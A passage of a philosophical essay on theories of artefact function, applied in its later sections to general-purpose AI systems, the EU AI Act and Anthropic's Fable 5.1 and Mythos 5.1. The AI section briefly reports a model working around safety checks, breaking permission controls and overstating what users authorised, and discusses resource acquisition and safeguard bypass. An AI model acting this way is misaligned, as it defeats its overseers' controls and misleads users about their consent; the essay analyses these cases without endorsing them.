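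Millikan replies that people read too much into the word "proper", which she used to mean "a thing's own". She also distinguishes normative terms from evaluative ones. A normative term gives a measure that actual things can depart from, and departing from it isn't necessarily bad. The unimpressive car falls short of what earlier cars did to keep the model in production, even if we don't care whether cars impress the neighbours.

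The reply works, but it leaves a rather weak standard. The customer with the dead light bulb could complain because of what the manufacturer had told her, and a history of demand doesn't give her those grounds. Users' demand can settle what counts as failing, but we need a further reason to say that the failure matters or that anyone has to fix it.

### How much designers contribute

On Preston's theory, a new invention has only system functions at first. Fastening wasn't even a system function of Sundback's zipper while its teeth slipped. Preston admits in her encyclopedia entry that a theory like hers faces an awkward choice between accepting this result and bringing in the designer's intention just for prototypes, which looks ad hoc.

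Accepting the result is less strange than it sounds. Sundback had a goal that the zipper didn't meet, and we can explain his disappointment by that goal without also assigning the zipper a function.

Preston's 2013 book, *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, gives a more general reason for not starting with designers, which is that people's purposes have a history too. In a society that eats off plates, each generation passes on the intention to make plates along with the plates. Nobody could intend to use a plate as a pot saucer in a society without potted plants. Preston concludes that it isn't reasonable to ask whether the purpose or the proper function came first, because the same social process reproduces both. She also prefers the term "material culture" to "artefacts", because "artefacts" would leave out things like the accidental footpath.

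Paths also show that the process may need little intention. MacIntyre (2015) points out in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* that walkers keep a footpath open just by walking on it, though each of them only wants to get to the other end. But he also questions how much Preston's view leaves to human beings. He defends the claim that features of our ability to think and act arise from the things we live among. He says Preston would reject this claim, but that her account of innovation, which he admires, doesn't rule it out.

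Preston can at least explain where new uses come from. The first person to put a plate under a plant pot was using something nobody had made for that purpose, and the idea of a system function allows for this. It also seems right that designers lose control in the long run. As the philosopher Hilary Kornblith has argued, when people no longer use a type of artefact as its maker intended, the users' idea of it seems decisive.

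Preston's theory has more difficulty with new artefacts. Someone who buys a new kind of device in its first week can't look to an established pattern of use, so she has to rely on what the designers have told her about what it ought to do. Under Preston's theory, the device has no proper function yet, so the theory provides no standard when the buyer most needs one. A use plan of the kind Houkes and Vermaas describe does provide a standard.

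### Two concepts in one field

Preston applies both concepts to the same spoon. Philosophers of biology have also asked whether each concept belongs to a different science. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, calls this between-discipline pluralism. On this view, evolutionary biologists mean selection history when they say "function", while anatomists and neuroscientists mean causal role. Garson rejects this view and defends within-discipline pluralism, on which a single science uses both concepts. According to Davini (2022), in *Function Pluralism in Biology*, most philosophers of biology hold the between-discipline view.

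Two recent studies show how the meanings differ. When Tim Caro and his colleagues said that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies, they were explaining why zebras have stripes, and they collected historical evidence about where the flies had lived. Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues studied the eyespots on butterfly wings and wanted only to show how the spots now help butterflies survive, by drawing attacks away from vital organs. We can't tell which sense a scientist has in mind just from her department.

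Supporters of the division argue that scientists in many fields talk about functions without mentioning selection, and that some of the things they study have no history of selection. Davini's example is a local ecological community, which doesn't descend from a parent community or belong to a population of competing ones.

Garson uses a point from Neander to answer the argument about how scientists talk. No two bodies are quite alike, and physiologists can't analyse each one separately, so they describe a body in which every part does what it is supposed to do. That description needs some account of "supposed to", and selection history is at least a very good one. So physiologists may be relying on history without mentioning it.

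He answers the other argument by saying that selection happens within an animal's lifetime as well as in evolution. An animal learning by trial and error keeps the behaviour that works, and the immune system multiplies the antibodies that fit. An immunologist or a neuroscientist can therefore find functions that come from selection without asking about the animal's ancestors. This answer works well for brains and immune systems, but it is less clear that it helps with the ecological community, which would need a selection process of its own.

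Biologists have faced the ambiguity within one science. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, which was cataloguing the elements of human DNA, announced that over 80 per cent of the genome was functional. Davini puts the rival estimate at less than 15 per cent. Critics accused the consortium of using "function" far too loosely and conflating the two concepts. Its scientists replied that molecular biology needs both. Some of the gap between the estimates therefore seems to come from the two sides counting different things.

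Garson says his argument is about biology, not artefacts, but much of it applies to artefacts too. An archaeologist may find a flint that somebody shaped to scrape hides and, beside it, a sharp shell that somebody picked up and used for the same job. Scraping is the flint's proper function if people kept making such flints because they scraped well, but it is only a system function of the shell, so she needs both concepts to describe the two tools.

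Neander's point applies only partly to artefacts. Technicians need an idea of a normal washing machine, as physiologists need one of a normal body. But technicians can get theirs from the machine's circuit diagram, which shows how the designers intended it to work rather than how it actually works. Physiologists have no such document, which is much of the reason selection history looks like the best source for their standard. Neander's argument therefore shows that we need some standard besides causal role for artefacts, but not that it has to come from history.

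### Technical, social and aesthetic functions

We can also classify an artefact's functions by the kind of goal they serve. On Crilly's account, a car has a technical function when it carries somebody to work and a social function when it expresses its owner's values or influences how others see them. It can also have an aesthetic function. Crilly disagrees with a product design textbook that says American cars of the 1930s had "non-functional" features such as tailfins. The same textbook says that manufacturers added these features to make products appealing, and he sees no reason to deny that appealing to people is a function.

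This classification is independent of Preston's distinction between proper and system functions. If manufacturers went on making tailfins because buyers liked the look of them, the tailfins had an aesthetic proper function. If you park your car across a gateway to keep other cars out, the car's function there is technical, but it is only a system function. A monist can accept all of Crilly's classes, since they don't give the word "function" a second meaning.

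Crilly defines function very broadly. Roughly, an artefact has a function if somebody takes it to be able to play some role for a person using it, so every use of an artefact exploits one of its functions. This gives up the distinction Preston was trying to protect, between what a thing is for and what people do with it, but it helps us notice which functions we habitually ignore. Crilly observes that researchers who study how people experience products tend to call "functional" the part of that experience that interests them least. If we judge a car only as transport, we have already decided that its other functions don't count, and calling them "non-functional" makes that decision easy to miss.

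### The charge of pragmatism

If a spoon's function depends on whether we ask why there are spoons or what this one is doing in the kitchen, that function may seem to depend more on us than on the spoon. The philosopher Adrian Cussins raised a similar worry about pluralism in 1992. He asked whether it was compatible with naturalism, the view that philosophy should fit the world as science describes it. In *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, Shaw (2016) finds that three pluralist positions, including Preston's, are all committed to a form of pragmatism. Pragmatists, roughly, judge a concept by what it helps us to do. Shaw thinks this commitment supplies the justification that pluralism lacked, and so answers Cussins.

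The turtle example is some reason to agree with him. Schwartz found nothing in the biological literature that settles whether a flipper is defective if it works well for swimming but can't dig, and he expects that most biologists would think the question pointless. He concludes that philosophers should propose definitions of "function" instead of trying to discover what the word already means. They should then check whether these definitions meet biologists' needs, such as sorting organs into kinds and saying which ones are defective.

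Pragmatism doesn't settle the dispute in Preston's favour, because a monist like Artiga can make a proposal on the same terms. But it does mean she only has to show that we would be worse off with one concept of function, rather than prove that English speakers use "function" in two senses. Her best evidence is that we want both to call a leaking spoon defective and to explain how an ordinary spoon opens a tin.

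System functions also depend more on our interests than proper functions do. Millikan points out that we have to choose what we want to explain before we can assign system functions to the parts of a washing machine. The machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. We also have to specify what conditions we are assuming, such as a level floor and the right voltage, and what counts as an input, since people used to pour hot water into washing machines from a bucket. Once we have made these choices, what each part contributes is a matter of fact. Proper functions require fewer choices, because whether people kept making washing machines because they cleaned clothes doesn't depend on who is asking.

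## Functions relative to the question being explained

Some philosophers give the choice of what to explain far more weight than Millikan does. They think that which function a thing has, or at least which function claim is worth making, depends on the question we are trying to answer (the claim's explanatory context).

Cummins's causal-role theory largely implies that a part's function depends on the question being explained, since it gives a part a function only relative to a larger system and an analysis of what that system can do. Marcel Weber (2026), in *Causal Role Theories*, applies this to the heart. Its function is to pump blood if we want to explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen round the body, but to thump if we want to explain why the circulation makes a noise. A doctor with a stethoscope may well want to know what the heart contributes to the noise, but it sounds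 odd to call that contribution a *function*.

### Where the analysis stops

The philosopher Carl Craver goes further in *Functions and Mechanisms*, his chapter of Huneman's collection *Functions* (2013), by describing what the heart does in four ways: it contracts, it expels blood, it pumps blood through the circulatory system, and it distributes oxygen and calories. A heart could contract on its own, but it can't expel blood without blood, or pump it around the body without veins and arteries in the right arrangement. Each description includes more of the heart's surroundings than the last, and someone has to decide how much to include.

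Craver says that investigators stop at whatever behaviour they want to understand, which he calls the topping-off point. One of his examples is the NMDA receptor, a protein on brain cells. Memory researchers describe it by its role in learning to navigate, while researchers who study chronic pain describe it by its suspected role in causing that pain. Philosophers call this view perspectivalism about functions. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* mentions Hardcastle's early and influential 1999 version.

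One of Craver's reasons is that scientists talk about functions in processes that go wrong. Biologists call a gene an oncogene because of its role in producing cancer, and the gene probably survived despite that role. Someone building a robotic arm for a patient to control by thought may look for brain signals that could move the arm, whether or not evolution selected them for anything similar.

His other reason is that facts about what caused what never imply that something *ought* to happen, unless we add a premise such as that it is good for an organism to live and reproduce. He thinks that when we call one heart healthy and another diseased, we have to justify the judgement ourselves and can't leave that to evolutionary biology.

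Garson would restrict the word "function" more than Craver does. In *Functional Sense of Mechanism*, he allows a choice among concepts of function based on past selection, present contribution to fitness, or design, but excludes those based on causal role. We would not have to say that oncogenes have the function of producing cancer, but cancer researchers would need another word for what an oncogene contributes to a tumour.

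### Four questions about an artefact

Craver's examples come mostly from biology. Dingmar van Eck and Erik Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, turn to artefacts and ask when it helps to mention a function. Their test is that an explanation should include the factors that made a difference to what we are explaining, and no others. They apply it to three requests for an explanation and to the task of improving a design.

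Van Eck and Weber think that explaining why the computer mouse was produced takes more than saying that a designer justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. We also want to know who the designer was, how he planned for people to use the mouse, what goal the plan served, and whom he told about the plan. The designer was Douglas Engelbart, and his goal may have been to let people give a computer commands without touching the keyboard. He may have had to convince managers in production, finance and marketing, since a device with no plan for using or selling it won't go into production.

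Once we fill in these details, the explanation no longer contains the word "function". Van Eck and Weber conclude that the function claim is only a heuristic here, a first step towards a better answer. They get the same result from Preston's theory. If we already know that an inventor wanted the mouse to indicate positions, adding that this was a system function does not further explain why the mouse was produced.

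Van Eck and Weber's verdict fits the first mouse better than the mice sold now. Someone who asks why companies *still* make mice wants to know what useful thing earlier mice did, and on a historical theory, having done it is what gives mice a proper function. Van Eck and Weber could reply that the history explains why mice are still made and "function" is only shorthand for that history. That seems true, but citing the function still answers the question correctly.

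Van Eck and Weber find function claims much more useful when the question is why an artefact isn't working, such as why an electric screwdriver won't drive screws. This question is about the difference between what the screwdriver does and what we expected it to do. Most of what happens inside a broken screwdriver also happens inside a working one, so a complete account of its parts would obscure the one difference that matters. Perhaps the motor no longer turns electricity into enough torque, or turning force. By saying that the motor is failing at its function, we can point to that difference and leave out the rest.

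The main example is the Functional Interpretation Language, which engineers use to work out how the failure of one part affects a whole machine. It describes a function by its trigger, its effect and its purpose. For a car's stop lights, the trigger is the driver pressing the brake pedal, the effect is the red lamps lighting up, and the purpose is to warn the driver behind. If the pedal is down and the lamps are dark, the engineer should suspect a broken circuit in the lamps or a damaged connection to the brake. If the lamps are lit when nobody is braking, the engineer should check the connection first. The engineer doesn't need to know how the pedal's lever works in either case.

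The engineer does need some detail about the failed part. Van Eck (2015) later proposed in *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science* that an explanation of a malfunction should describe the fault in detail and everything else abstractly.

To find out how a device works, engineers may take it apart, guess what each component does, and then remove the components one at a time to see how the device behaves without them. A full explanation of how an electric wok heats its bowl, for example, describes the wok's components, their behaviour and their arrangement. It doesn't have to mention functions, but van Eck and Weber say function claims help us find out which behaviours belong in the explanation. We also understand the wok better if we know that its heating coil helps to spread heat across the bowl by turning electricity into radiation.

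This case is closer to that of the mouse than their verdicts suggest, because here too the function claim helps us reach an explanation that we could state without it. The main difference is that there are more facts to sort through. The coil also glows, expands and adds to the weight of the wok, and somebody who doesn't know what the coil contributes can't tell which of these facts belong in the explanation.

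Van Eck and Weber conclude that function claims are useful for redesign because they let us judge whether a new component is better than the old one. In their example, a wok heated its bowl unevenly because the heating elements sat in too narrow a channel, so engineers designed a thicker bowl with a different shape. Both bowls conduct heat, and we can report that the new one spreads it more evenly without mentioning a function. But to call the new bowl *better*, we have to know that spreading heat evenly is one of its functions.

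### Three descriptions of one motor

Engineers use "function" in different senses, and some use it in several senses at once. Pieter Vermaas, who developed the ICE theory with Houkes, distinguished three common meanings: the desired behaviour of an artefact, the desired effect of that behaviour, and the purpose for which somebody designed the artefact. Van Eck and Weber illustrate them with the motor of an electric screwdriver.

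If "function" means desired behaviour, the motor's function is to convert electricity into torque, heat and noise. Engineers who use the word this way account for everything that goes in and comes out, so that the description obeys the conservation laws. If "function" means desired effect, the motor's function is to produce torque. If it means purpose, the function is the state of affairs that the designer wanted the motor to bring about, which is that a rotational force exists.

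The motor's purpose sounds much like its effect. The two are easier to tell apart for the whole screwdriver, whose effect is to tighten screws and whose purpose, in van Eck's account, is to have materials connected. He also points out that we can work out an effect from a full description of the behaviour, but not the other way round. For example, petrol and electric cars both accelerate, though they convert energy differently.

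All three descriptions of the motor are correct, and each is useful for a different job. A mechanic may notice a fault because a purpose isn't being met, and then look for the missing effect. Someone replacing the motor needs to know its full behaviour, because the new motor has to work with the parts around it and its heat has to go somewhere.

The phrase "desired behaviour" is a little misleading, because nobody desires the heat and noise. Engineers include them so that the energy inputs and outputs balance. Van Eck adds that when engineers study how an existing device works, they use "function" for its actual or expected behaviour, without implying that anybody wants it. An engineer can therefore include noise in a motor's function, although Artiga requires, at a minimum, that a theory exclude noise from a fan's function.

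The engineer who does this has described how the motor works, but hasn't said what would make it a good one. Knowing how the motor works doesn't tell us what it is for, as with De Ridder's steam engine.

### From explaining to judging

If function claims vary with the question, the standard of good performance may vary too. The three descriptions of the motor suggest different tests. An engineer who thinks of its function as a behaviour might measure how much of the electricity becomes torque rather than heat. One who thinks of it as an effect might check only that there is enough torque to drive a screw, and a motor could easily pass that check while wasting most of its power. A carpenter who cares about the screwdriver's purpose will look at whether the boards hold together. If they separate because the screws were too short, the purpose hasn't been met, even though nothing is wrong with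 the screwdriver.

Asking a different question about an artefact need not change the standard it is judged by. Imagine an electric screwdriver that is supposed to drive screws into oak but can't. A mechanic asks why it fails, a designer asks how to improve it, and a historian asks why the company made it. They will say different things about its motor, but the torque needed to drive a screw into oak is the same for all of them.

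The standard does change when people have different goals. In another chapter of Huneman's collection, Vermaas and Houkes describe function claims as highlighting the capacities that make a use plan succeed. They mention that people ride bicycles for transport and for exercise. The actions are much the same, but the goals differ. A heavy bicycle that is hard to pedal is poor transport, but it may be good for exercise.

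Some function claims answer a researcher's question without setting a standard that anybody would want an item to meet. On Craver's view, an oncogene has a function in producing a tumour, but an oncogene that never produces one is not a bad gene, and the person who carries it has no reason to complain. To judge how well something performs, we need both a fact about what it contributes and a goal that somebody has reason to pursue.

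Even when devices share a goal, that goal may not fully settle how to judge them. Van Eck and Weber suggest that a halogen lamp might do the coil's job better because it produces less heat, less noise, or both. If one replacement is quieter and another wastes less heat, we can't choose between them just by knowing that both are meant to turn electricity into radiation.

*Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a theory that ties functions directly to goals. One claimed advantage is that the theory can specify a proper *rate* of functioning, which is whatever rate serves the relevant goals in the circumstances, regardless of who is asking. A heart that beats 150 times a minute, for example, is working properly if its owner is running for a bus, but not if its owner is sitting in an armchair.

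A theory of this kind has to say which goals are relevant. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* objects that a similar account, which starts from goals such as survival, explains the standards for functions in terms of goals but leaves the standards for goals unexplained. The objection is less serious for artefacts, because the relevant goals are usually people's, and we can ask people what they want and why.

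### The objection that anything goes

If our interests determine functions, it seems anything could count as a function. Marcel Weber notes that many critics have attacked Cummins on roughly this ground, with effects like the heart's thumping in mind. The objection is more troubling when it concerns standards, because every failure would count as a success at something. For example, a manufacturer whose electric screwdriver overheats and can't drive screws could say that it is for warming hands and does that very well.

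Craver replies that we choose the question but not the answer. For example, the ancient physician Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste, so he took the wall down the middle of the heart to be a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, which helped him correctly identify what its muscles do. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* uses the case to show that people who assign the heart different functions will pick out different parts as important. But the facts limit which functions we can assign, since the wall doesn't filter blood in a healthy adult heart, whatever we want to explain.

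Craver also has a test for whether a part belongs in the explanation of what a system does. We should be able to change what the system does by interfering with the part, and change what the part does by stimulating or inhibiting the system. Some claims about function can require much more evidence than this. Craver lists six traditional criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter, a substance that carries signals between nerve cells. For example, the sending cell should make the chemical and release enough of it to affect the receiving cell, and something should then clear it away. Some known neurotransmitters fail at least one of the six criteria, but a scientist's interest in a chemical is not enough to make it meet them.

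*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that Craver can't separate facts from interests as fully as he wants. Craver believes that mechanisms really are arranged in levels, with working parts made up of smaller working parts. But we use functions to decide which parts belong to a mechanism, so if functions depend on our interests, the levels do too. The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which nerve cells affect one another through electric fields. Its mechanism cuts across the levels that scientists find when studying ordinary signalling between the same cells.

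This is a good objection to Craver's view of levels, but a weaker one to his reply about functions. Even if we can divide the brain into levels in several ways, it is still a fact that interfering with one thing changes another.

The causal facts rule out false claims about functions, but the overheating screwdriver may really warm people's hands. To reject the manufacturer's claim about its function, we have to consider why somebody is asking about the screwdriver.

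De Winter (2011), in *A Pragmatic Account of Mechanistic Artifact Explanation*, shows how explanations can be better or worse suited to a purpose. He imagines a machine that moves a wooden box down a slope, up on an elevator and down another slope. One explanation of how it works lists these stages and the part responsible for each. A second adds the forces at each stage. A third starts from the materials, such as the oak parts and lubricated slopes, and works up to what the machine does.

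De Winter concludes that the best explanation depends on what the person asking wants to do and already knows. Knowing that the parts are oak helps someone who wants to screw the machine to a base plate. Someone building a fireproof version won't be using oak, so they need to know the stages. Before anybody had travelled in space, a person would have needed to know about the forces to predict how the machine would behave in orbit. People who have seen films of objects floating in a space station can predict this without knowing about the forces.

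The same is true when somebody asks which tool to buy. If a customer wants a screwdriver to put up shelves, "this one warms your hands" may be true, but it is a bad answer to her question. It is still a bad answer if the manufacturer points out that other customers might want to warm their hands.

### Relative and arbitrary standards

A standard is relative if it depends on something else, such as a purpose. It is arbitrary if there is no reason to use it instead of another. Whether a shoe fits is relative to a foot, but the shop assistant doesn't decide whether it fits. Similarly, we have to say what somebody wants to do with a screwdriver before we can ask how well it performs, but after that the answer depends on the screwdriver.

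Marcel Weber thinks a similar account may work even for organisms. He discusses versions of the causal-role theory on which functions can be objective features of organisms, if we understand their dependence on our interests somewhat differently.

People can still choose the purpose badly. Dr Geyser's X-ray machine removed hair, but it also caused cancer, which anyone who asked only about hair removal would have missed.

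The manufacturer of the hot screwdriver makes a different mistake. He tests it, finds that it can't drive screws, and only then decides that it is for warming hands. His standard is arbitrary because he chose it to fit the result, and he would have found something to praise whatever the result had been. He could avoid this by saying what the tool is for, and for whom, before he tests it.

People may not share a purpose even when it is stated in advance. A commuter and someone who rides for exercise can agree on every fact about a heavy bicycle and still disagree about whether it is worth buying, without either being mistaken.

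## What a general-purpose AI system is for

A bicycle has a few common purposes, but people use the same chatbot for a great many. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks whether ChatGPT is intended for answering questions, automating office work or comforting somebody on a bad day, and answers, "Possibly all of them." Such a system is general-purpose, meaning that people use it for many different tasks that its makers didn't list in advance. Before we can say what it is for, we have to settle whether we mean the product, such as ChatGPT, or the model inside it, because people often use one name for both.

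### The model and the system

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word, for example whether "door" or "chair" is more likely after "Someone opened the". Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) say in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that such models are not designed to perform tasks or to behave in any particular way. Developers have to turn the model into an assistant. They can give it written instructions, train it further on examples of good conversations, or adjust it towards the answers that people rate more highly. They may also connect it to tools such as a search engine.

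According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025), the trained model is only part of an AI system. The system also includes other software, an interface and hardware. The model is like the motor in an electric screwdriver. If a manufacturer put the same motor in a fan, what the motor ought to do would change.

The difference between a model and a system affects test results. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the pair, says that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's website, where the company adds standing safety instructions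 to each conversation, although the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same in both tests. The safety score therefore depended partly on the instructions, and reporting it under the model's name alone omits this.

Sometimes a system contains a second model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, released in June, automatically passed certain requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test of Fable 5 on hard biology questions may therefore have partly measured Opus 4.8.

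The line between model and system is less sharp than the motor example suggests. Gabriel and colleagues' account of language models fits one that has only learned to predict text. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic also trained it to be an assistant that behaves according to the values in a document called Claude's constitution. So the weights had already been trained for a purpose before anyone added safeguards or an interface.

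### What the designers intend

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. A system's function, in their sense, is roughly what its designers intend it to do. Defining assistants by function fits the word better than defining them by capabilities, because "assistant" is the name of a role. A sales assistant is *supposed to* recommend products to customers, whether or not she is good at it.

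A definition by function also allows for malfunction. Suppose a system sends an email that its user didn't expect. If an AI assistant were anything that performs tasks in line with its user's expectations, this system wouldn't be an assistant, just as a dead bulb wouldn't be a bulb on von Wright's definitions. On the definition that Gabriel and colleagues prefer, it is a malfunctioning assistant.

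They distinguish malfunctioning from "functioning improperly", which is achieving the intended function by an unintended mechanism. Anthropic found some possible examples when it monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1. The system had worked around safety checks or broken permission controls to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says these and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. Which term applies depends on how much we include in the system's function. If the user got what she asked for, we might say that the system functioned improperly. But its function includes keeping to her expectations, so if the shortcut would have surprised her, the system malfunctioned.

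Gabriel and colleagues deliberately keep moral terms out of their definition, so an assistant that plans a burglary exactly as its user expects is performing its function. They don't think that makes the plan acceptable, because they also want assistants to respect the interests of developers and society. Vaesen similarly judged the safety of the X-ray hair remover by a standard that didn't come from its function.

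The definition suits general-purpose systems because it leaves the user to supply the task. The designers intend one broad function, which is to help people with whatever they want done, within limits, but each user brings a different standard for that help. A novelist may want an assistant to invent people and places, while an accountant can't use one that invents figures. We therefore can't count the standards a general-purpose system has to meet by counting its functions.

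### When two AI systems count as the same

Suppose two hospitals each have a copy of a diagnostic system. Ferrario tries to answer questions like whether test results for one copy hold for the other, using a scheme that Carrara and Vermaas developed for artefacts in general. They sort artefacts into kinds by function. Two artefacts of one kind are the same if they also share an operating principle (the rules by which their parts work together) and a normal configuration (the generally accepted arrangement of the parts). An aeroplane and a rocket are both for flying, but they fly on different principles, so they are not the same artefact.

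Ferrario sorts AI systems into kinds by their "techno-function", the technical capability their designers intend, such as predicting credit risk. He can't apply the rest of the scheme directly. He thinks medical AI systems, for example, don't all share one operating principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the norms of the place where people use them. Spam filters and chatbots also usually lack a standard arrangement of parts.

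Ferrario uses trustworthiness to define when two AI systems are identical. A system's trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments it has to keep, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%". Its trustworthiness level, τ, measures how well it is keeping them at a given time. For a toy system with only that commitment, Ferrario sets τ at 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9, at 0.5 if it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, and at 0 if it is below 0.7. Two systems *x* and *y* of the same kind, put into service at the same time, are identical at time *t* if and only if they have the same profile and τₓ(*t*) = τᵧ(*t*).

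Ferrario's criterion allows two systems with different parts to count as the same, and it determines which differences matter. In an example from Ferrario's later paper, a government is buying two face-recognition systems for border control at airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster and the vendor wants more money for it. The officials reply that the extra speed doesn't benefit passengers who are standing in a queue anyway. Under the criterion, the faster system counts as different only if speed is among the commitments. Both systems have the same function, identifying people, so the officials and the vendor have to argue about the commitments.

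The criterion gives an odd result when a system deteriorates. If the toy system's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.8, its level drops to 0.5 and the original system no longer exists. But a doctor who complains that the hospital's system "has got worse" means that the same system used to be accurate and now isn't. Ferrario compares the change to taking a watch apart, and notes that we can define levels so that small drops in accuracy don't change them. His answer is sensible for a regulator who has to decide whether old test results still apply. It is less convincing about the doctor's complaint, which makes sense only if the original system still exists.

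### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes legal duties depend on what a system is for. Ferrario quotes its definition of intended purpose: "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". This includes the context and conditions of use, as specified in the documents the provider supplies. The Act therefore counts the provider's intention only if it is in writing. This makes the definition closer to a use plan, which a designer has to communicate to users, than to the simple intentional theory.

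Some systems count as high-risk because their intended purpose is on the Act's list of uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and border control. Providers must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. If the intended purpose later changes, the law treats the system as a new one that needs a new assessment.

The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is essentially a use that departs from the intended purpose but that we could expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems. It defines a general-purpose AI model as, roughly, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products.

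The definition of a general-purpose model describes what the model can do, which is the type of definition that Gabriel and colleagues avoided. It gives no purpose that the model could fail to serve. The provider of a product built on the model still has to write down an intended purpose, and if that purpose is broad, few uses count as misuse. For example, if the provider writes only that its chatbot is for answering questions, then asking it how to poison a neighbour falls within the intended purpose.

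Providers can avoid this absurd result by listing exceptions. Anthropic, whose Irish company is the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, lists prohibited uses in its usage policy. Ferrario wants providers to list such uses as fully as they can and to document three sorts of function. A chatbot's techno-function is to generate text from prompts. Its use-functions are the practical things people can do with it, and its social functions are roles, such as "virtual therapist", that it takes on as people interact with it.

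Ferrario says that specifying the techno-function is necessary but not enough. The techno-function sets a very low standard, since a chatbot that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question would still be generating text from prompts. The standards that users care about come from the other two kinds of function, which are harder for a provider to specify in advance because users help create them. Ferrario acknowledges that the intended use of generative AI is vague and that the paperwork could become prohibitive.

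### Conflicting ends and late intentions

A provider is only one of the parties that give an AI system a purpose. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, follows Aristotle in holding that an artefact's ends come from outside it, from the people who make and use it. Training may reward one thing, while the company that deploys the system, the institution that adopts it and the person typing may each want something different. Fourie points out that these ends can align, conflict or partly overlap.

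A system's purposes can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. A bed, for example, must be stable and roughly level to sleep on, whatever it is made of. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that something is necessary for reaching a given end. Fourie argues that acquiring resources may become necessary in the same sense if training rewards long-range planning and resources are scarce where the system operates. He says that this is not a malfunction.

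He seems right about how such behaviour could come about, but that doesn't settle how to judge it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant reserves every spare room for weeks ahead so that it never runs short. It may be doing just what its training rewarded, but it is failing by the hospital's standard because surgeons can't find a room. Fourie allows for this when he says that an artefact can malfunction relative to intention while it operates according to its actual structure. So when the ends conflict, we need to say whose end a behaviour defeats before we call it a malfunction.

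Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises a difficulty for any account that relies on intentions. We can't observe intentions directly, and the word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. It is therefore easy to reconstruct the intention after seeing the result and call almost any harm "unintended". Großmann is criticising the concept of misalignment, which is roughly an AI system's departure from what people intend, but his point applies to functions too. The manufacturer of the overheating screwdriver invented a function to turn a failure into a success, and a developer could respond to an accident by denying that the system ever had the relevant function.

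Großmann proposes fixing the intention in advance. He compares this to the law of negligence, which judges an action by what somebody could have known at the time. A usage policy or a statement of intended purpose can fix the intention for an AI system, if the company publishes it before the accident. Großmann doubts that fixing a target would settle what AI systems in general should aim at, because people's values conflict and change. But a company can say what one of its products is for without resolving that disagreement.

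### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's two September releases are a useful test for the accounts of function because they share the same model, so any difference between them must come from something else. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its safeguards block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. Mythos 5.1 is for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and some of these safeguards are relaxed for them. Anthropic says it already does this for life scientists and will soon do so for cybersecurity specialists. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests fixes.

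Ferrario's criterion implies that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two systems, at least if blocking those tasks is a commitment that only Fable 5.1 has. In a similar example of his, a company launches its chatbot in a second country and adds content moderation and a "user safety" commitment. The chief executive calls it another version of the same system, the engineers say it is a different one, and Ferrario thinks metaphysics may support the engineers.

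Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 could still share one function. Anthropic intends both to be assistants, so on the intentional theory we could call that their function and treat the safeguards as limits on it. But Anthropic also says that it designed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which sounds like a more specific function that Fable 5.1 lacks. Both descriptions fit Anthropic's intentions, and the theory gives us no way to choose between them. A tester who chose the more specific one would set Mythos 5.1 a harder test in those fields.

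On the selection-history theory, a system's function depends instead on why such systems exist now. The history here is short. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as an upgrade to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the company keeps making Mythos models because defenders find them useful, helping defenders is a function of Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 has a different history, involving a wider public. Anthropic says it considered customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, so what people wanted from earlier models has already shaped this one. Because the two histories differ, the theory suggests two functions.

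An AI model that finds weaknesses in programs can help a security team repair them or a criminal gang break in. On the causal-role theory, the model has both functions, one relative to the team and the other relative to the gang, and neither is more correct than the other.

Suppose an attacker gets past Fable 5.1's safeguards and gets help with breaking into a hospital's computers. Helping him is not a function of Fable 5.1 if only the designers' intentions count, but it may be if users' intentions count as well. Artiga would ask how much control the attacker has over the artefact. He controls one conversation, but not the model or its safeguards, so his intention gives him only a weak claim to give Fable 5.1 a new function. Someone who stole the weights and ran them on his own machines would have a much stronger claim.

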